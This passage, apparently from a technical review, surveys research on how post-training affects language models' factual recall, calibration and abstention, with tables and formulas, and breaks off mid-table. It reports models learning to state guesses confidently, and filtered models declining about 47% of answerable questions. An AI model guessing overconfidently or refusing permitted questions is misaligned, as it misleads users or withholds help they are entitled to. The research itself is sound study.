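Wang and colleagues also explain why a calibration reward often leaves stated confidence bunched at a few high values. Before training with this reward, fewer than 5% of responses from three released models gave a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so the model gets little training on low confidence values, which it rarely states.

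If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating the number $c_i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward, then the signal to raise that number's score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% in only 1 of 100 samples, the training signal toward 30% is 0.004. If it states 30% half the time, the signal is 0.106, about 25 times as strong. Training may therefore be slowest for models that almost always overstate their confidence, which need correcting most.

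After training with RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one math dataset than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had learned to be less confident in general, but it still did not lower its confidence enough on harder questions.

CalibSFT addresses this with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers draw 50 responses to each problem and calculate confidence targets from a mixture like DCPO's. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model practises expressing the full range of confidence levels. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones so that it isn't trained to copy mistakes.

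On its own, CalibSFT more than halved ECE on math, and accuracy fell by less than one point. This also supports the independence claim, though less directly than FUT, because training on correct solutions could also change the answers. On the other datasets, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61, so stated confidence was closer to accuracy on average but less useful for deciding which answers to trust. Following CalibSFT with RLCR raised AUROC to 0.71.

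These results complicate the expression claim because post-training can change stated confidence, but a late stage may mostly change how often the model uses habits it already has. All three models had already been through post-training, so the experiments do not show how much of the preference for high numbers came from pretraining.

### Learning when not to answer

Developers can teach abstention in much the same way as hedging. They can sample a model's answers, find the questions it usually gets wrong, and train it to reply "I don't know" to those. The effect on accuracy then depends on what they count. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. After training, it declines 50 of them, including eight that it would have answered correctly:

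| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of all questions | 40% | 32% |
| Right answers out of questions attempted | 40% | 64% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 60% | 18% |

The model scores eight points lower on the first measure and 24 points higher on the second, but its factual knowledge may not have changed. Researchers could test this by requiring it to answer every question. If accuracy returned to 40% with the same answers as before, the training would have changed only which questions the model answers. If accuracy stayed lower, the training would have changed the answers too.

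A model has to give up fewer right answers when its confidence separates them from errors more reliably. In the earlier simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut errors from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range for factual questions, it would still discard about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95, which is higher than they found for any method on such questions.

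Training a model to express uncertainty better cannot remove this drawback if the model lacks the information to recognise its errors. Yona and colleagues cite work in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the effect did not carry over to factual errors. A model can report that it deliberately broke a rule, but it may have no internal sign that a date it gave is wrong.

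Post-training can also make models worse at abstaining. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a set of tests with which Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason often made them less likely to decline to answer when they should. This fits the results for correctness rewards, which give a model no incentive to abstain.

Released models show a similar trade-off. Yona and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on all questions in SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions, against their accuracy on the questions they attempted. Most leading models rarely declined to answer, so their two scores were almost the same and they made many errors. Models that were more accurate on attempted questions usually declined far more often and gave fewer right answers overall, and no model came close to scoring well on both measures.

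The most informative comparisons would be between two models that answer a similar share of all questions correctly but abstain at different rates. If both get 25% right, a model that declines to answer 5% of the questions gets 70% wrong, while one that declines 50% gets 25% wrong. Such a pair would show that the share of right answers does not determine how often a model guesses. It would not show that post-training caused the difference, because released models usually differ in pretraining too. The more cautious model might have stored different facts, or it might have a clearer internal signal of which names it recognises.

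## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning barely changed a model's answers, probably in part because the model itself generated the training responses. Ordinary instruction data comes from people or other models, and some of it states facts the base model never stored. Training on those facts can make a model fail questions it previously answered correctly.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) set up the experiment that most later work follows. They first sorted factual questions by how well the base model could answer them, using many prompts with different worked examples. A fact is "highly known" if the model's top answer is right under every prompt, and "maybe known" if it is right under only some. It is "weakly known" if the right answer is never the top answer but sometimes appears in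 random samples, and "unknown" if it never appears.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more errors on other questions, and more still when the training set had a larger share of unknown facts. Errors also increased on kinds of facts that the training set did not cover. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

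### How much accuracy the new facts cost

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training set had 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. The test used other highly known facts of the same kinds, so a wrong answer meant the model had lost access to something it could reliably recall before.

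During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and test accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. A copy trained only on the known facts showed no such decline.

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to freeze part of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to storing facts. The other remedy, self-distillation, lets all the weights change but adds a KL penalty, like the one used in RLHF, to the usual loss:

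$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The teacher is a copy of the model saved after one pass through the known facts, when it has learned the format but nothing new. These are the results at the end of training:

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only, all weights | – | 95.8% |
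| Known and unknown facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown facts, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation let the model learn almost all the new facts and still prevented most of the loss of old ones.

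The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning left them at about 85% on the test facts, compared with 95% to 97% after training on known facts only, and self-distillation kept them at about 95%. The result for freezing is less certain. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that training all the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting and that they had to train only one component of them, but their figures for the small model show the opposite.

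These experiments are evidence against the answers claim, including the weaker version that covers only the top answer. Both copies of the model had the same pretraining, and the 16,000 short fine-tuning questions are a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data. Yet the top answer changed on roughly one in six facts that the model had previously recalled under every prompt.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on weakly known facts, by contrast, fell from about 16% to 5% when the training set contained only highly known facts, and hardly fell when it also contained unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts may make harder ones less accessible. Removing unfamiliar facts from the data therefore does not guarantee that the model can still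 recall every fact it has stored.

### Interference between similar names

Three things might explain why fine-tuning a model on facts about one place makes it forget facts about another. The model may have limited capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Fine-tuning may train it to answer even when it has not learned the answer. Or the model may represent similar names in similar ways, so that a change meant for one name also affects the others.

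To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were random.

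Neither limited room nor a general habit of answering explains this difference well, because the number of facts and the form of the questions were the same. The researchers also replaced parts of the realistic names with random characters to create intermediate cases. This table shows the results for 10,000 invented facts, with the similarity measured in the base model before any fine-tuning:

| Invented names | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
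|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Let $k$ be the model's internal representation of a place and $u_y$ the output direction that raises the score of answer $y$. One training step on a new place with answer $a$ changes the score of $y$ for an old place by approximately

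$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. If the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, the step also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to how similar the two names are inside the model. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once enough of these changes add up to overcome Italy's lead.

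Changes toward different countries partly cancel, so in this account their combined size grows with the square root of the number of new facts. A hundred times as many facts would produce a combined change about ten times as large. The model should remember a fact longer when the correct answer has a large lead over the alternatives, which fits the greater losses among maybe-known facts. The spread of the answer distribution would therefore also affect accuracy, since two models with the same top answers could forget different numbers of facts after the same training.

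The account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much. Random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, about two-thirds of the value for realistic names, but caused only a fifth as much loss.

Self-distillation probably works because it acts on the model's outputs, where a wrong country starts to become more likely than the right one. Penalising changes in the weights was much less effective, leaving accuracy at 80.9% in the main experiment. In the experiment with invented places, applying the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

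Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference might disrupt recall of a fact without erasing it from the weights. Their test cannot distinguish disrupted recall from erasure because it records only whether the model produces the right answer.

### Attention to the name in the question

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, November 2025) attributes the errors to a different change. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They further pretrained a base model on the facts for 2,000 of them, then used half of those people for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model.

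Fine-tuning on one kind of fact about unknown people, such as their universities, reduced accuracy on that kind of fact by more than half. It also reduced accuracy on other kinds of facts and on real questions drawn from Wikidata. When the training data still included known examples of the same kind, accuracy fell slowly at first as the share of unknown facts rose, but without those examples even a few unknown facts seriously reduced accuracy.

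Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer. Attention to the name fell along with accuracy. This would make sense if the name does not help predict the answer. For an invented person such as Darreus Hsiao, the model can at first lower its loss by learning which fields of study are common, without using the name. If it then does the same for people it learned about earlier, it will ignore the name, which it needs to answer correctly.

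According to *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that training a model on poorly stored facts led it to give generic but plausible answers even when it had encoded the right one.

To test whether attention was the cause, Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the output of the attention layers during fine-tuning. Accuracy improved considerably on the kind of fact affected and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to the name in the Wikidata questions fell further, so reduced attention to the name cannot fully explain the errors.

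When the model was trained on unknown facts and then on a small set of known ones, which made up 20% of the data, its accuracy approached that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the known facts in from the start worked less well. Training on known facts last also helped with kinds of facts that the final set did not include. The model could not have relearned those from that set, so at least some of the lost answers must have remained in its weights.

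The two accounts may describe different phases of learning. Dang and colleagues usually trained for three passes, too few for the model to learn most of the unknown facts, so ignoring names could still help. Kaplan and colleagues trained for much longer, and their models learned nearly every new fact, which is impossible without using the names. Their training data also included known facts of every kind, and Dang and colleagues found that accuracy fell slowly under that condition. This would explain why accuracy in Kaplan and colleagues' study stayed high until the model began to learn the unknown facts.

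Kaplan and colleagues disagree more directly with Dang and colleagues about how errors spread. Kaplan's group varied the names and kept the question the same, while Dang's group varied the question. In the reasoning tasks of Dang's group, training on unknown facts reduced accuracy by 26% on the same task, by 17% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7% on a task with the same meaning but different wording. Similar names and similar wording could both spread errors, but neither study varied both.

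### Learning to guess

A model can also learn to guess without forgetting anything. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest. The table shows what each effect would do on its own, assuming that guesses are always wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| After learning to guess | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| After damage to recall | 50 | 10 | 40 |

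Many papers would report both damaged recall and learning to guess as an increase in hallucination, but only damaged recall lowers the share of all questions answered correctly. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about whether it also learned to guess on the others.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the guessing. Their idea is that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question easily, but can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is

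$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training response or reward for example $i$. The model then gives the same kind of response to unfamiliar questions later on.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only how they labelled the unfamiliar examples. In a multiple-choice experiment, they made B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question. The model still favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions, but as questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved toward an even split between B and C.

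In one experiment, three versions of a model were fine-tuned on trivia questions. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly declined to answer instead. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" responses, but assigned to questions at random, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. When a model abstains therefore depends on which training questions are paired with "I don't know", not just how many.

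Reinforcement learning had the same effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options was worth

$$0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$$

The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining carried the same 3-point penalty as a wrong answer, but declined when declining carried no penalty. Without that penalty, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right.

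Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know links accuracy to expressed uncertainty, because each example teaches both what to say and how confidently to say it. Suppose the data includes a correct, unhedged birth date for an obscure chemist. The effect of this example depends on what the base model knows. A model that has stored the date mostly learns a format, while for one that has not, the easiest thing to learn is to state a plausible date without hedging. Data in which every sentence is true can therefore teach a model to state falsehoods confidently.

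Developers who add facts to the tuning data may also change how the model responds to unrelated questions that it still can't answer, which would count against the independence claim. The evidence on changing how a model handles unfamiliar questions is more favourable to the claim. The trivia models that learned to guess on such questions and those that learned to decline both answered familiar ones mostly correctly, so developers could change what a model does when it lacks an answer with little effect on the answers it has.

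Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", and longer training then stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model attempted. This change both removes the new facts and teaches the model to abstain, so the result can't show which of the two helped.

### Restricting instruction data to what the model knows

If unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess, removing them from the instruction data should make it guess less. In August 2026, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 prompts and responses written by volunteers for Open Assistant, an open chatbot project. They used a method called Recall Rewrite to fit the responses to the knowledge of the base model Qwen3-4B.

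A helper language model splits each response into claims. For every claim that depends on knowledge, it writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The helper model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the response with a refusal. About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims counted as known.

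The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models to describe 500 varied entities and write biographies of 500 people, and checked each claim against Google results or Wikipedia. The last row is calculated from the two above it:

| Measure | Entities, original data | Entities, filtered data | Biographies, original data | Biographies, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests declined | 2 | 55 | 4 | 252 |
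| Supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 76.6% | 84.2% | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Unsupported claims | about 2,500 | about 1,200 | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |

Filtering removed over half of the unsupported claims about entities and more than three-quarters of those in biographies. It also removed a quarter of the supported claims about entities and half of those in biographies. Becker and colleagues describe this as more caution about when to answer, not more accurate writing at the same level of detail. The refusals mostly concerned entities about which the ordinary model had made things up.

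The model also declined to answer too often. On a test that replaced nouns in ordinary questions with invented concepts, filtering led it to decline 79% of unanswerable questions, up from 51%. Filtering also led it to decline about 47% of answerable questions, up from about 24%, as calculated from the reported precision.

General ability changed little. The average over tests of coding, math, following instructions and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The largest drop, 3.2 points on following instructions, came entirely from the model refusing 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

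Filtering changes the length of responses and the number of refusals as well as their facts. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three more models on data with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each, varying only which knowledge-dependent claims the answers contained:

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Share of biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
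| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained on answers with no unknown claims learned to decline often. Kang and colleagues' theory predicts this, because the other two datasets also contained confident answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge. Replacing half of the unknown claims with known ones had almost no benefit, so partial filtering may achieve little. The answers in the fully known dataset were somewhat longer, which the researchers could not avoid.

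A simpler method, FLAME, replaces the written responses with ones the base model generates. It did not reduce errors in this study, since those responses contain the base model's mistakes.

### From invented facts to ordinary instruction data

Experiments that deliberately train models on unfamiliar facts exaggerate the problem in some ways. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training questions concerned unknown facts, while only about a fifth of the knowledge-dependent claims in the Open Assistant responses failed Becker and colleagues' test. Those claims also appear in longer answers that teach the model many other things. Developers usually train on instruction data for only a few passes, which gives a model less time to learn new facts and forget old ones.

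Kaplan and colleagues checked this with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. The small Qwen model's accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% after three passes, then fell to 80% after five. That was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. Accuracy ended at 85% with self-distillation and at 86% with training limited to the attention layers, so both remedies also worked on ordinary data, although the differences rest on few questions.

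Learned guessing seems more likely to carry over than damage to recall. Becker and colleagues found it with ordinary responses and a normal fine-tuning procedure. Training on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset, did not prevent it. A model trained on that dataset declined one biography in 500, and only 34% of its claims were supported. But later training can reduce guessing. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model declined 9 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning, while the share of supported claims rose from 31% to 52%. Becker and colleagues did not test whether filtering the data would still help after those stages.

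Xu and colleagues also used ordinary chat data, reducing the training signal toward confident statements on claims marked as poorly supported. They report better overall factual scores for several models. In two of their main tests, PopQA and TriviaQA, the models received retrieved documents with each question, so those scores are weak evidence of what the models could recall unaided.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models have usually stored more facts, so fewer of the facts in the same instruction data should be new to them. The tuned models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison were more accurate than their base versions on MMLU, which suggests that any forgetting was smaller than the gains from other sources. However, an overall score cannot show whether a model lost some facts while improving on others. To find out, researchers would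 need to test the same facts before and after each stage of a full post-training run, with enough different prompts to distinguish forgotten facts from those that are harder to retrieve.

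## Raising factual accuracy after pretraining

Post-training can make a model answer questions it used to fail, even when the training data does not contain the answers, although fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can have the opposite effect. The improvement is possible if the model stored a fact during pretraining but rarely produces it. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed when given B and asked for A.

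### Rewarding right answers without written reasoning

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions. The models had no search tools, and the prompt asked for one short answer with no written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each answer, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

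To make sure the models did not simply learn the test facts, the researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. They compared the questions by meaning and had a language model check the closest matches. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. The table shows accuracy before and after training:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
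|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 16 percentage points on the first three tests but hardly changed on SimpleQA, where the models were almost never right to begin with. Larger models also improved, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 going from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Before training, it was about as accurate as the 7-billion-parameter version was after training. The larger model has probably stored many more facts, so accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a model has stored.

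Some of the measured gain may come from grading. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge model accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a rise of 14, while the human graders accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, which suggests that the models had not learned to produce wrong answers that it would accept. But it rejected 11 correct answers from before training and only 5 from after, so the models may have learned to word correct answers in a way the judge recognised.

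Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions did much less for Natural Questions, changing accuracy by between −0.7 and 2.6 points, but on PopQA it achieved about four-fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning. PopQA asks a few kinds of question, such as who directed a film or what a person's occupation is, about many subjects. A model can therefore improve by learning which answers are common for each kind of question, without recalling anything more about the subject.

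### How a right answer reaches the top

The training algorithm, GRPO, draws five answers to each question and compares their rewards. Suppose a model names Monroe as the third president in 50% of samples, Jefferson in 20%, Adams in 20% and Washington in 10%. A typical group of five then contains one right answer, so the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The weights on the right answer and on each wrong one are

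$$\frac{1-0.2}{0.4} = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.2}{0.4} = -0.5$$

The update makes Jefferson more likely and the wrong answers in the group less likely. If repeated updates multiply Jefferson's probability by six before rescaling, the results are:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Jefferson | 20% | 60% |
| Probability of Monroe | 50% | 25% |
| Top answer | Monroe | Jefferson |
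| Chance of at least one Jefferson in 5 samples | 67% | 99% |
| Chance of at least one Jefferson in 16 samples | 97% | nearly 100% |

The model could already produce the right answer, and almost any set of 16 samples would have included it. Training made it the most likely answer. The earlier reweighting formula allows for this when the penalty for change is weak, and Yang and colleagues used a very weak penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$.

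This example describes a question in the training set. The model was never rewarded for answering the test questions, so any improvement on them must come from a more general change in how it answers. For instance, it might learn to rely less on how familiar a name is and more on how closely the name is linked to the question. Yang and colleagues describe the change as a stronger ability to recall facts but do not identify the mechanism.

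Reinforcement learning did more than make the original models' most common answers more likely. Taking the most common of 32 answers from each original model improved accuracy only slightly, so on many of the questions that reinforcement learning fixed, the original model's most common answer must have been wrong. This counts against even the weaker version of the answers claim, which covers only the top answer.

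However, Yang and colleagues started with models that had already been through instruction tuning, and did not test versions with pretraining only. A base model might rank Jefferson first, instruction tuning might lower his rank, and reinforcement learning might then restore it. Their results show that a late stage of post-training can change the top answer, but not that the final model recalls more than its base model could with a good prompt.

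The gains also don't settle whether the independence claim is true. When Damani and colleagues rewarded their model only for right answers, it ended up badly overconfident. Training for recall uses the same kind of reward, so it could also make a model sound surer on questions it still gets wrong.

### Whether the models already had the answers

To see how often the right answers had been within reach, Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from each original model. They then looked at the Natural Questions items that the original model had failed when it gave a single answer, always choosing the likeliest next token. The more often the right answer had appeared among the samples, the more likely training was to fix the question:

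| Right answers among 128 samples | Share of failed questions fixed by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

In the last row, more than half of the samples were already right. Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the model's most common answer. Many of these repairs therefore did not require changing the answer the model already gave most often.

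After reinforcement learning, one or two samples from the model were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 samples had been before. With 256 samples, most of the difference between the original and trained models disappeared. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to give facts it had already stored.

But a model that has not stored a fact can produce it by chance in 256 attempts. If it guesses evenly among 100 plausible answers, the right one will appear at least once 92% of the time. The repair rates are better evidence, because if the model had no information favouring the right answer, training on other questions would make that answer its top choice in only about 1 in 100 cases.

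Conversely, a model may have stored an answer that never appears in the samples. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from all 128 about 28% of the time. Such missed answers may explain some of the repairs in the table's first row.

Such questions were also useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equally large sets of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, sorted by how often the original model had answered them correctly. Training on questions with no right answers in 128 samples, about 18% of the full training data, produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Questions with 3 to 64 right answers produced 70%, and those with 65 or more produced 31%.

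If a model gave no right answers to a question in 128 samples, it can learn from that question only if a right answer appears during training. With five samples in each of eight passes, the model gets 40 attempts at each question. A right answer with a probability of 1% would appear at least once for about a third of such questions, and GRPO would then give it a large weight. If all five answers in a group are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them about which answer is right. This may be why training failed on SimpleQA.

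The 83% figure is less surprising given that an equally small set of moderately hard questions did nearly as well. Most of the improvement seems achievable with few training facts, which fits a general change in recall better than learning particular facts.

### Better recall, longer reasoning and exposure to data

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can also help it recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. The model answered 45.2% of questions correctly when made to skip its reasoning, 60.1% when it reasoned as usual, and 61.2% when also told to think step by step.

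They then trained it on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the answer and its format. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on reasoning from the original model that had led to right answers. These are the results when a separate language model extracts the answer from each reply before grading:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
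|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Under stricter grading that required an exact match, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Part of that increase probably came from shorter answers, because the reward gave only half credit for correct answers with extra words.

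Longer reasoning does not seem to be the main cause of the improvement, since its average length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens. Where training had corrected an answer, the model often just named the right one sooner. The gain was much larger on TriviaQA than on the other tests, so practice with that dataset may have helped. Zhang and colleagues point out that Ma and Hewitt did not separate the effect of better access to stored facts from the effect of exposure to data.

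Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models recall facts by moving through related ones. To describe medical code 57.95, for example, a model might recall the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the replacement of a urinary catheter. On multiple-choice questions about such codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%, compared with 54.1% for the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3. When both were prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes, R1 scored 79.2% and V3 scored 71.7%.

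DeepSeek-V3 had therefore stored much of the information it seemed to lack. But the first comparison does not measure recall alone, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons privately even when the prompt asks only for an answer. The models' training also differed in many ways.

Zhang and colleagues examined exposure to data more directly in a controlled experiment. They took PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B had failed three times and counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in Dolma, a public collection of training text. They trained the model on 731 facts whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested it on 208 facts whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. Training covered directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test covered other kinds of fact, including composers, parents and capitals.

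| Training on the 731 rare facts | Right answers on the 208 common facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the supplied answers | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers, sampled once | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning on its own right answers, sampled afresh for each batch | 9.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with fresh samples | 10.1% |

The model could not have learned these answers, or even what such answers usually look like, from the training questions. The control is imperfect because Dolma is only a stand-in for Qwen's own pretraining data. The test set also contained only questions the model had failed, so its score could not fall. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly would miss it three times in a row about half the time, so some improvement could occur by chance. But on the same test, the fine-tuned model answered only two more questions correctly, compared with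 21 more after reinforcement learning. To find the net effect on accuracy, the researchers would also need to test questions the model had originally answered correctly.

Another weakness of the reward is that it gave full credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in a response of up to 10,000 tokens. Training could therefore have encouraged longer reasoning or lists of several guesses.

Each of the three studies leaves a different alternative explanation open:

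| Study | Could longer reasoning explain the gain? | Could exposure to similar questions explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No, the models wrote only an answer | Partly, though gains also carried over between datasets other than SimpleQA |
| Ma and Hewitt | Only a little, since the reasoning barely grew | Partly on TriviaQA, less on the other tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | Possibly, since responses could be long | Unlikely, since the kinds of fact differed |

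Better recall is the one explanation that fits all three, although its exact share of the gains is unknown.

The studies disagree about what makes reinforcement learning work. Zhang and colleagues found that penalising wrong answers added almost nothing once the model trained on fresh samples of its own right answers. In Yang and colleagues' study, a similar method without penalties raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 3 to 7 points, compared with 13 to 16 for reinforcement learning. That method drew new samples only once per pass through the data, which may explain its smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues' test of 208 questions was also too small to rule out a benefit of several points from penalties.

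### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

These results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA*, which implies that a small amount of tuning should be enough to bring out what a model learned in pretraining. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning base models on up to 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following and questions that combine facts. Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as

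$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 10, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.07. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

The same study shows why the human preferences reported in *LIMA* are weak evidence of accuracy. Llama-3-8B answered 14.7% of grade-school math problems correctly after training on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 math examples. Yet GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the *LIMA*-trained model's responses better in 84% of comparisons.

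Raghavendra and colleagues also tried to add knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after the base model's data ended. A direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question might ask who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version that had practised two-step questions about older facts. The table shows the number of right answers out of 100:

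| Information about the event | Direct, base | Direct, post-trained | Two-step, base | Two-step, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
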